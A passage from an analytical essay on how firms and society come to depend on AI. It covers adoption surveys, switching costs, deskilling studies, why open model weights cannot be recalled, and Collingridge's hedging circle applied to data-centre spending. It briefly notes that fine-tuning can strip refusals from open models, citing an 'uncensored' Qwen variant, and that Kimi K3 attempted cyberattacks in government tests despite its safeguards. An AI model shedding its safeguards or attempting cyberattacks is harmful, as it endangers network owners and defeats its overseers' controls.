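| UK government telephone survey | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp, payments by US businesses | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | published early 2026 | 69% |
| McKinsey, 97 countries | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

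These figures do not contradict one another, because they count different things among different firms. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and a firm can pay for software that its staff hardly use. Any of these surveys can track how quickly firms are adopting AI if its question stays the same and the firms stay similar. None of them measures how long a firm could keep working without AI.

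Britain's statistics office, the ONS, cites research in which 43 percent of American workers and about 36 percent of British workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. Some of them may be using chatbots without their employer knowing, so managers may underestimate how much their firm depends on AI.

### How deeply they use it

Most evidence on how deeply firms use AI suggests that few have redesigned their work yet. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. According to Tabarrok, 95.7 percent reported no effect on their total number of employees over the previous six months in the Census Bureau's survey between November 2025 and February 2026, while 2.3 percent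 reported an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease.

These results could miss some of the change, because a firm can stop training people for a task, or lose a skill, while its headcount stays the same. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Even the cut that executives expected is far smaller than the invented insurer's loss of two thirds of its handlers.

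British firms that use AI are adding tools slowly. The Next Web (2026) reports, from official data, that the average rose from 1.4 AI technologies per firm to 1.6. But the number of tools doesn't measure how much a firm depends on them, since a firm may depend completely on one tool or could drop five without much trouble.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, measures delegation more directly in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. When people wrote a blog post or article in the chat product or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, they typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude work through longer tasks by itself, they typically gave it a single instruction. Across all kinds of output, Claude's freedom to make decisions was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point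 scale. About two thirds of this difference came from people delegating more within the same tasks, rather than choosing different ones.

Part of the difference remained when people used the same model in both places. This suggests that dependence grows partly through the product around the model. A firm may hand over whole jobs after its supplier adds a tool that opens files and runs programs, even if the model has not changed.

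Anthropic reported in January 2026 that use through the API, which lets a firm's own software call a model, is more automated than use through chat. The software may call the model thousands of times a day without any employee deciding to use it. Anthropic's figures cover only its own products and do not show what a customer could do without those products.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, in 49 percent of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This figure is cumulative, so it includes tasks that people tried once with Claude and then went back to doing by hand. It shows how widely AI could spread, but is weak evidence of how many workplaces now depend on it.

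British finance has gone further than most industries in adopting AI, though firms still supervise it closely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 80 percent of respondents had deployed AI agents but only 2 percent gave them much autonomy, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Fewer than a tenth expected agents to carry out trades in the coming year. These percentages are rough because about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they described their own practices.

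### One supplier, or AI as such

How much a firm depends on an AI supplier is how much it would lose if that supplier withdrew, while its dependence on AI in general is how much it would lose if it could not use any model. The insurer would need $900,000 to replace its supplier and $6 million to do without AI, and it could reduce one of these costs while increasing the other.

A firm can become less dependent on its AI supplier while becoming more dependent on AI. Suppose an insurer builds a gateway, software that can send each claim to any of several companies' models. It keeps its tests up to date and signs a contract with a second supplier in advance. Changing supplier now costs $300,000 instead of $900,000. Managers feel safer, so they cut the number of claims handlers from 50 to 20. Hiring and training another 30 people would add $900,000 to the cost of giving up AI, even before counting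 extra contractors.

The survey of British financial firms mainly shows that they depend on outside suppliers. Third parties provide AI in 53 percent of the systems that firms consider most important (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety. A bank with two suppliers can replace one that fails, but it may not notice the failure if it relies on that supplier to report it.

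Wraight also reports that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, sees sovereignty as a matter of control and choice. Having a choice of suppliers helps a firm if one company raises its prices or withdraws its model, but helps much less if several companies' models have the same fault or regulators decide that no model should do a particular job. A firm could keep a downloadable model in case it loses its supplier, but it would still be using AI.

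### What happened when access stopped

Occasions when people lost access to an AI model give better evidence of dependence than surveys of firms' AI use. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they were attached to the older model's conversational style, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. By then only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people.

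The company needed about six months to make a change it had first tried to make overnight. But most users moved to the company's newer models, so the episode is evidence of attachment to one model rather than of an inability to work without AI.

Firms that build software on a model usually get some notice before the supplier retires it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. If the invented insurer moved to a newer model from the same supplier, it could keep its contract and most of its data links. It would pay $435,000 for new prompts, tests and two months of running both models, a little under half the cost of changing supplier. Regular retirements also help with correction, because a firm that has to replace its model every year or two has good reason to keep its tests ready.

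*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during unannounced ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. This suggests that some investors waited for ChatGPT to return instead of analysing the news themselves. But an outage of a few hours is a poor guide to the effects of losing the service permanently, because people who expect it back have little reason to find a substitute.

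A longer interruption began in Italy at the end of March 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also started making more use of tools to bypass internet blocks, so the recovery does not show that programmers had learned to work without ChatGPT.

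The 50 percent figure looks fragile. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample of more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ChatGPT ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few firms could have redesigned their work around it.

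In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. The six months was the government's judgement of how long these agencies needed, not a measured switching time, but it is longer than the three months assumed for the insurer.

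In all these cases, people could still turn to other models, so the cases test dependence on one model or supplier. Studying people who worked without AI help after getting used to it is more useful for learning what would happen without any AI.

### Loss of skill

Some of the most direct evidence of dependence comes from four centres in Poland that began using AI during colonoscopies to help find growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

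The doctors were experienced, so the fall was not a failure to learn. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study does not show whether the doctors would have regained their skill after a few weeks without AI.

A similar problem has appeared in trials with learners. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students and gave some of them access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students who never had access, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm to exam results.

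In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who could use AI did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Some people who used AI to ask about concepts still did well. How a firm's staff use AI may therefore matter as much as how often they use it, but adoption surveys do not record how they use it.

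Claude users are more positive. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 of them, 68 percent thought they were learning more with AI and 57 percent thought it had made their skills more valuable. Those who delegated more were just as likely to think they were learning. But Anthropic accepts that people can lose skills while believing they are learning, and that its data do not rule this out.

People can become unwilling to work without AI before they lose the ability to. METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, ran trials in which it paid experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that 30 to 50 percent of the developers had held back some tasks from the trials because they did not want to do them without AI. They could probably still have done those tasks without AI,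 but their employer might have trouble persuading them to.

### Fewer computer science students

A society's reserve of skilled people also depends on how many enter a profession. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate enrolment fell by 18 percent and graduate enrolment by 27 percent. Undergraduate enrolment must therefore have fallen by about 7 percent in the first year, so the decline has sped up.

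AI is a plausible cause, since students who expect it to do entry-level programming have less reason to study computer science. Another possible cause is that technology companies cut hiring after a boom in 2021 and 2022. Computer science had also grown so quickly that some decline may be a return to normal. Some students may have chosen degrees in data science or AI that universities count separately. Many graduate students come from abroad, so visa rules could explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrolment.

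Even if AI caused the whole drop in enrolment, the reserve would shrink slowly. If programmers work for 40 years, each year's graduates are about 2.5 percent of the profession, so a class that is 18 percent smaller reduces the total by less than half a percent. Most students who started in 2026 would not have graduated until about 2030 anyway. Whether current programmers keep practising matters much more for the next few years.

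### Software that is easier to replace

AI may also make firms less dependent on their past choices. Old software is one of the most common reasons firms stay with a supplier, because rewriting it is slow, expensive and likely to introduce errors. Two projects in 2026 suggest that rewriting it is quickly becoming easier.

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines of Bun's code to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, so the project may have had more help and computing power than an ordinary customer would get.

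GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, which writes code for customers, in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), reports that one engineer did most of the work with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

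If a firm can replace a large program in weeks, it can correct an old design decision much more easily. It could also leave a supplier whose software once seemed irreplaceable. This is a gain in corrigibility, but counting how many firms use AI would miss it or even record it as greater dependence.

If AI cut the insurer's costs for prompts, data links and non-AI claims software by 90 percent, the effect on its total costs would depend on what the insurer was trying to leave.

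| Change of course | Cost before, $ thousand | Cost with cheap rewriting, $ thousand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 900 | 666 | 26% |
| No AI, 150 handlers | 1,000 | 460 | 54% |
| No AI, 50 handlers | 6,000 | 5,460 | 9% |

If an insurer wants to stop using AI, low-cost software rewriting helps most while it still has its claims staff. Once it has let them go, this helps little, because a model can quickly write claims software but cannot bring back 100 experienced handlers.

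Rewriting may also shift some of the firm's dependence to the model that writes the new code. The finished program can run without any model, so the firm keeps it even if the supplier closes. But if nobody at the firm understands the code well, the firm will probably need AI again to repair or change it. Another company's model might do this just as well, in which case the firm depends less on one supplier and more on AI in general. A firm that plans to give up AI also has to write the replacement software before it loses access. It can do this with a year's notice, but not if a ban is sudden.

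This dependence may not be much worse than what firms already put up with. Engineers often inherit large programs from people who have left, and they manage with tests and documentation. AI could improve both, and could explain old code that nobody at the firm understands today. An observer could check by timing engineers as they repair the same fault, without AI, in the old and new versions of a program.

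## Why released model weights cannot be recalled, and what can still be corrected

The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back copies that other people have downloaded. If the developer later finds a fault, it can correct only its own copy.

### From upload to finished product

Developers usually publish a model's weights by uploading them to Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. Suppose a published model turns out to give dangerous advice about combining medicines. The developer can fully withdraw it by deleting the page only if nobody has downloaded the weights yet, and for a well-known model the first download may come within minutes.

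A developer can no longer withdraw a model once someone else has a copy, because the copy runs without contacting the developer. The files for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, total 1.4 terabytes and take about three hours to download at one gigabit per second. The news site Forkast points out that anyone can copy these files elsewhere and run them on machines with no internet connection.

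After a developer releases a model's weights, other companies store their own copies. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, notes that some users get models from other hosts, such as ModelScope, and that cloud services may keep copies for their customers. Deleting the original download page does not remove these copies.

People also start changing the model, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) or by compressing it (storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware). Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied the download history of 851,000 models and found that a new layer of organisations between the original developers and the users now does this work. Their versions can be more popular than the original. In late October 2026, Hugging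 Face's *Models* page listed 117,000 downloads for a version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and 1.38 million for another group's compressed copy of it.

Once the weights are released, the developer also loses much of its power to patch the model, even for people who want the patch. It can publish corrected weights, and users of the original can install them. But a compressed or fine-tuned version stays uncorrected until whoever made it repeats that work on the new weights. If a pharmacy's website runs on such a version, the firm that built the website then has to install the updated one.

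In an invented example, 80 percent of the people at each of these steps pass the correction on.

| Model inside the product | People who must act | Products corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 80% |
| A compressed copy | 2 | 64% |
| A fine-tuned version of a compressed copy | 3 | 51% |

If 400 products use the original model, 400 use a compressed copy and 200 use a fine-tuned version of a compressed copy, about 320 of the 1,000 keep the fault. This happens because some people have closed their accounts, moved to other projects or never heard about the problem, even though nobody has refused to cooperate on principle.

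### Models served over the internet

The owner of a closed model can change one set of weights on its own servers, and every user gets the change with their next request. For example, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight. An owner can also block an account or refuse a type of request without changing the weights.

This control has limits. Customers who would have to pay to switch may oppose a withdrawal, and competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, a process called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. If he is right, withdrawing Fable would not remove what Kimi K3 had learned from it.

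### Collingridge's signs applied to a release

By Collingridge's four signs, an open-weight model looks very flexible to the person who downloads it, because a copy is nearly free, arrives within hours and runs on chips that have other uses. The unit size is a single copy, which a user can try on one task before relying on it. Training a frontier model takes a lot of capital, but publishing its weights costs almost nothing more. However, the developer cannot undo the release, and the four signs do not show this.

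The reversal cost formula from earlier does no better, because it starts from promised payments. The developer has promised none, so the formula gives zero. But suppose 100,000 people hold copies and the developer offers each of them $1,000 to delete theirs. If 99 percent accept, the developer has spent $99 million and 1,000 copies remain. Any one of those can be copied to replace all the others for almost no money. The developer also cannot check whether the people it paid kept backups. The cost of a complete recall therefore has no clear upper limit.

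How much the remaining copies matter depends on what is wrong with the model. Persuading 99 percent of users to replace a model that gives bad advice about medicines prevents most of the harm. But if the model can help someone break into computer networks, most of the harm may come from a few people who would never replace it. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that as open models get better at hacking, the danger that people will misuse them is "persistent and irreversible".

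Collingridge's definition of a corrigible decision still correctly excludes the release of open weights, because nobody can undo the harm of a bad release quickly and cheaply. But his list of signs that a decision will be hard to correct includes high cost, which fits a reactor but not open weights. Weights are hard to recall because copying them is so cheap that nobody can collect all the copies. An observer could add a fifth sign, the number of people who would each have to agree before anyone could withdraw the technology. Withdrawing a served model takes the agreement of one company, while withdrawing open weights would take the agreement of everyone who has a copy.

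Weights are both a file that anyone can copy and, once loaded on suitable hardware, a working machine. A list meant to identify inflexible technologies therefore has to cover them, even though Collingridge's examples were machines and a defender of his might argue that publishing any information is irreversible.

### Counting copies and descendants

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Cumulative downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, doubling every 4.6 months on average. Alphabet's spending commitments grew at close to the same average rate over a similar period, although cumulative downloads, unlike spending commitments, can never fall.

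Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, but a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, and still found old software repeatedly fetching models that hardly anyone used. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's claim that its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million Qwen downloads in total by March.

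The number of descendants is more useful for judging how many models a correction has to reach. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. Qwen has the largest family. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day during the first seven months of the year. That implies there were roughly 110,000 at the start of the year and that the number was doubling about every 15 months. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

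Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's, so counts are comparable only if they were made the same way. These counts also leave out versions that firms keep private, and some may miss derived models whose makers did not name the model they started from.

An observer could measure depth by counting the links between a model and its base in family trees like those in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The fine-tuned version of a compressed copy in the table above is two links deep, so two groups have to redo their work before a correction reaches it.

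The best public data on share of use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and Longpre and colleagues think its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. Mozilla's survey of developers suggests a more even split, with 79 percent using open models, 71 percent using closed ones and half using both.

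### Months behind the best closed models

Closed models usually reach a new level of ability first. Until an open model matches them, people can study that ability while the closed model's owner can still switch it off. The lag between closed and open models therefore roughly measures how long society has to find a problem before it becomes irreversible.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and looks up when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

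Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index, and Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Estimate | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 |
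| Mozilla, length of task | 4.4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 |

The larger gap on private tests may mean that some developers train their models to do well on the public ones. The gap can also be wider for particular abilities. In a simulated attack on a computer network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the leading American models completed 28.5, according to TechInformed.

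It is less clear whether the gap is closing. The UK institute had put it at six to ten months at the start of 2025. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line for one index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had warned against trusting the line because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. Raschka's figures for the day each model's weights came out also show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

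Even the longer estimates leave little time. In the earlier example, people took eight months to discover a fault in a widely used model. If an open model with the same fault appears after four months, its copies will have been spreading for four months by the time anyone notices.

### Moonshot's choices before release

A developer cannot correct a model's weights after releasing them, so it has most of its influence before the release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and offered it through its own apps immediately, but promised on its Kimi blog to publish the weights by 4 November. Before publishing them, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

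| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Moonshot removed security content from two stages of the new model's training but kept general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). With the security content included, the model would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3. Removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the ability to attack software therefore seems to come from general programming skill, which no developer is likely to remove.

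According to Maier, Moonshot reasoned that an open model should not extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. It judged that K3.1 Pro was less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

This rule is sensible for a single release but protects less well over a series of them. Each developer can truthfully argue that its model adds little to what is already available, and because nobody can withdraw earlier models, that baseline only rises. Moonshot's open models went from 33 to 81 percent on this test in just over three months.

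Research on other models gives some support to filtering training data. Training a finished model to refuse requests is less durable, because the knowledge stays in the weights and fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, sometimes by accident. Hugging Face lists a modified Qwen model, labelled "uncensored", with 1.73 million downloads. Teaching a model material it never learned takes more data and effort than weakening its refusals, but filtering does not prevent someone from doing so later or from supplying the missing facts with a request. Kimi K3's safeguards were weak to begin with. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that they did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks in tests by American and British government institutes.

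A developer can also serve a model for longer before publishing its weights. Suppose public use reveals half of a model's serious flaws every 60 days. Moonshot's 12 days would reveal 13 percent of them, and six months would reveal almost 88 percent. Flaws found before release are still easy to fix. But waiting means users get the weights later, and a competitor may publish an equally capable model first, in which case the delay protects nobody.

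### What can still be corrected after release

Hosting sites can make a model harder to find. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that 1.5 percent of the model pages on Hugging Face receive 99.2 percent of the downloads, so the site could stop most new downloads of a dangerous model family by deleting a small number of pages, though existing copies would remain. A government could also ban open models, but Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

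Licences give developers some influence over large companies such as banks, whose lawyers will probably take restrictions seriously, but criminals will ignore them. The lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose licence requires a security review for users above a $10 billion threshold. Google's licence for early Gemma models allows the company to restrict use remotely. Courts have not tested many of these terms, and other models have permissive licences without such terms.

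Hardware is a stronger limit for the largest models. Loading Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most people who want to run it have to rent them. Cloud companies could refuse to run a particular model if they can tell which one a customer has loaded. This would do little to restrict smaller models. Among models of known size, those with over 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) account for only 1 percent of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top score on one widely used index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Compression and better training also let smaller machines run more capable models each year.

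Better models can draw users away from faulty ones. Meta's Llama models handled 37.4 percent of the open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2025, and a year later none of them was in the monthly top ten, according to Lambert and Brand. Yet total Llama downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. Some of these downloads were probably automated, but people were still building on Llama, which accounted for about a tenth of new derivative models. Replacement works for users who want the best available model, but someone who values an old model for a dangerous ability has no reason to switch.

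Society can also defend itself against what the models do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A browser maker can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, which works even if thousands of attackers have the model. The published weights also stay the same while defences improve, at least until someone trains a stronger descendant. But defence shifts the work of control from the developer to everyone who has to update their software, and hospitals or small firms with old systems may take years to do so.

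### Users' freedom to keep, inspect and repair a model

Developers cannot recall open weights because users hold their own copies, which is also why users value them. ChatGPT users who lost GPT-4o could only ask OpenAI to bring it back. If they had held the weights, they could have kept using it. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease offline with a model on their phones. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the wish for greater control as one reason open models have succeeded. Lambert is also concerned that, without open models, a few companies could control a very powerful technology.

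Open weights also make it easier to leave a supplier, because a firm can move the same model to another cloud company and keep its prompts and tests. The firm can also repair the model itself. In the example of bad advice about medicines, a hospital with its own engineers could fine-tune its copy as soon as it found the fault, even if the developer had gone bankrupt or denied the problem. The ability to patch the model then passes from one developer to many users, some of whom will patch it well.

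Many users lack the means to do this. In Mozilla's survey, 27 percent of developers cited computing costs as a difficulty with open models, 24 percent cited maintenance and updates, and 18 percent cited fine-tuning. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. A small clinic might be safer with a closed model that the company behind it patches for all users.

Outsiders can test how an open-weight model behaves, but they often cannot trace a fault to the data that caused it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that releasing only the weights can leave a model's training data and development history hidden. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data received 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025.

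Outside researchers can test the same released weights for as long as they like, without permission, whereas the owner of a closed model may change or retire it before anyone can repeat an experiment. Openness therefore probably makes mistakes faster to detect but slower to correct. If outside testing cut detection from eight months to three, work on a fix could start five months earlier. That would help a great deal if most of the harm came from users willing to install the fix, but much less if it came from people who wanted to keep the fault.

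## How alternatives to the main AI path are lost

Open weights let a firm leave its supplier, but the model it moves to will probably be much like the old one. Nearly all leading models, open or closed, are large neural networks that companies train on similar chips in similar data centres. If this approach proved mistaken, people could switch quickly only if someone had maintained a working alternative. Collingridge used the hedging circle to explain how such alternatives can disappear even when planners try to be careful.

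### Building in case of a shortage

In Collingridge's example, energy planners expect demand to grow with the economy. A shortage would close factories and leave homes cold, so they choose a generous forecast. They have few ways to meet it other than large central power stations, so they order more of them. When the stations open, utilities have extra electricity to sell. Households buy electric heaters, factories buy electric furnaces, and consumption rises towards the forecast. The planners then base their next forecast on this higher consumption.

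Genus and Stirling explain that planners in this loop think of error as failing to supply what they forecast. They hardly notice a surplus, because customers soon use it. Expanding the existing system therefore seems safer than investing in small local plants or in saving energy, and these alternatives stay undeveloped.

An invented example shows what happens when planners count only shortages. Suppose a country's electricity demand is equally likely to grow or stay flat over the next decade. The planners can build large stations now for $40 billion, or build nothing and risk a shortage that would cost $70 billion. A third option is to spend $5 billion now on insulation and prepared sites, then build small plants only if demand grows. The small plants would cost another $40 billion and arrive a little late, causing shortages that cost $5 billion.

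| Cost, $ billion | Demand grows | Demand stays flat | Average | Average cost of shortages alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stations now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Build nothing | 70 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Prepare, then build small plants if needed | 50 | 5 | 27.5 | 2.5 |

Planners who look only at the last column choose the large stations, although preparing for small plants has the lowest total cost whenever the chance of growth is between 20 and 78 percent. If they build the large stations and demand stays flat, the utility will probably cut its prices to sell the spare power. Consumption will then rise, and it will look as if the country had needed the stations all along.

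In his 1983 book, Collingridge attacked the argument that countries should develop nuclear power as a hedge against energy shortages. A good hedge costs little to keep and is quick to expand. Nuclear power is a poor hedge because a country that waits for a shortage before ordering reactors will get them years too late. To have them ready, it must build the reactors and their fuel plants before it knows whether it needs them. By then it has paid for most of a nuclear industry and has less money for anything else.

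This argument depends on having an alternative that is quicker to build. If the small plants in the example could not be built, the large stations would be cheaper than doing nothing whenever the chance of growth was above 57 percent.

### How far the energy forecasts overshot

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

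| Forecast | Energy use in 2000, exajoules | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963, middle case | 141 | 37% |
| Last US government forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% |
| Revised version of the government forecast, 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% |

The government forecast assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6 percent a year, as it had for two decades. Over 28 years, that would have multiplied energy use by 2.7, but actual growth of a little over 1 percent a year multiplied it by only 1.4. Hudson and Jorgenson predicted energy prices fairly accurately but still expected far too much consumption, because their model left little room for technology to become more efficient.

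Forecasts of nuclear power were much worse. The Energy Information Administration once expected the United States to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Marvel and May's *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy*, but the country had 98 gigawatts that year.

Not all of these were honest mistakes. Craig and colleagues say the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, designed a 1962 report to sell nuclear plants by arguing that electricity demand would keep growing. Aykut, in *Reassembling Energy Policy*, a study of Germany and France, notes that people cite forecasts both to support and to criticise government intervention.

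Amory Lovins's *Energy Strategy* (1976) was one well-known exception. It contrasted federal policy with a path based on efficiency and renewable energy. Its scenario matched total energy use in 2000 almost exactly, though partly by luck. Lovins expected consumption to be falling by then, but it was rising, and he expected no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country had. Energy experts who favoured nuclear power gave his study the lowest grade for analytical quality, while those who favoured conservation gave it nearly the highest.

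These errors support only part of Collingridge's account. Planners made generous forecasts, but demand did not grow to fit them. Oil prices jumped, people used energy more efficiently, and utilities cancelled many of the plants that would have produced the surplus. In California, state analysts noticed in the late 1970s that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so demand from air conditioning could not keep growing as before. They correctly predicted slower growth, and the state's efficiency rules helped bring it about. The hedging circle is therefore better understood as a tendency that prices, regulators or careful analysis can interrupt.

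### Fear of building too little AI

Several people who decide how many AI data centres to build have described the risks much as Collingridge's planners did. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (quoted in Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*). In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting" (Bloomberg, *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors*, 2025). He also said that Meta was "aggressively front-loading" capacity in case AI reached important milestones early (PYMNTS, *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*, 2025).

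Zuckerberg did consider that Meta might build too much. On that call, he described the "very worst case" as having built a couple of years too early (Meta, 2025). Meta would lose some money on depreciation but would "grow into" the capacity. This is very close to the reasoning that Collingridge criticised because, on this view, a surplus that the company will eventually use hardly counts as a mistake.

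On the same call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that planning ahead would give the company "flexibility and option value" in 2027 and 2028. She meant the freedom to use more computing later, whereas in the earlier example of the bank, option value came from not building. The freedom Li described is valuable when chips are scarce, but a company that builds to get it can no longer save that money.

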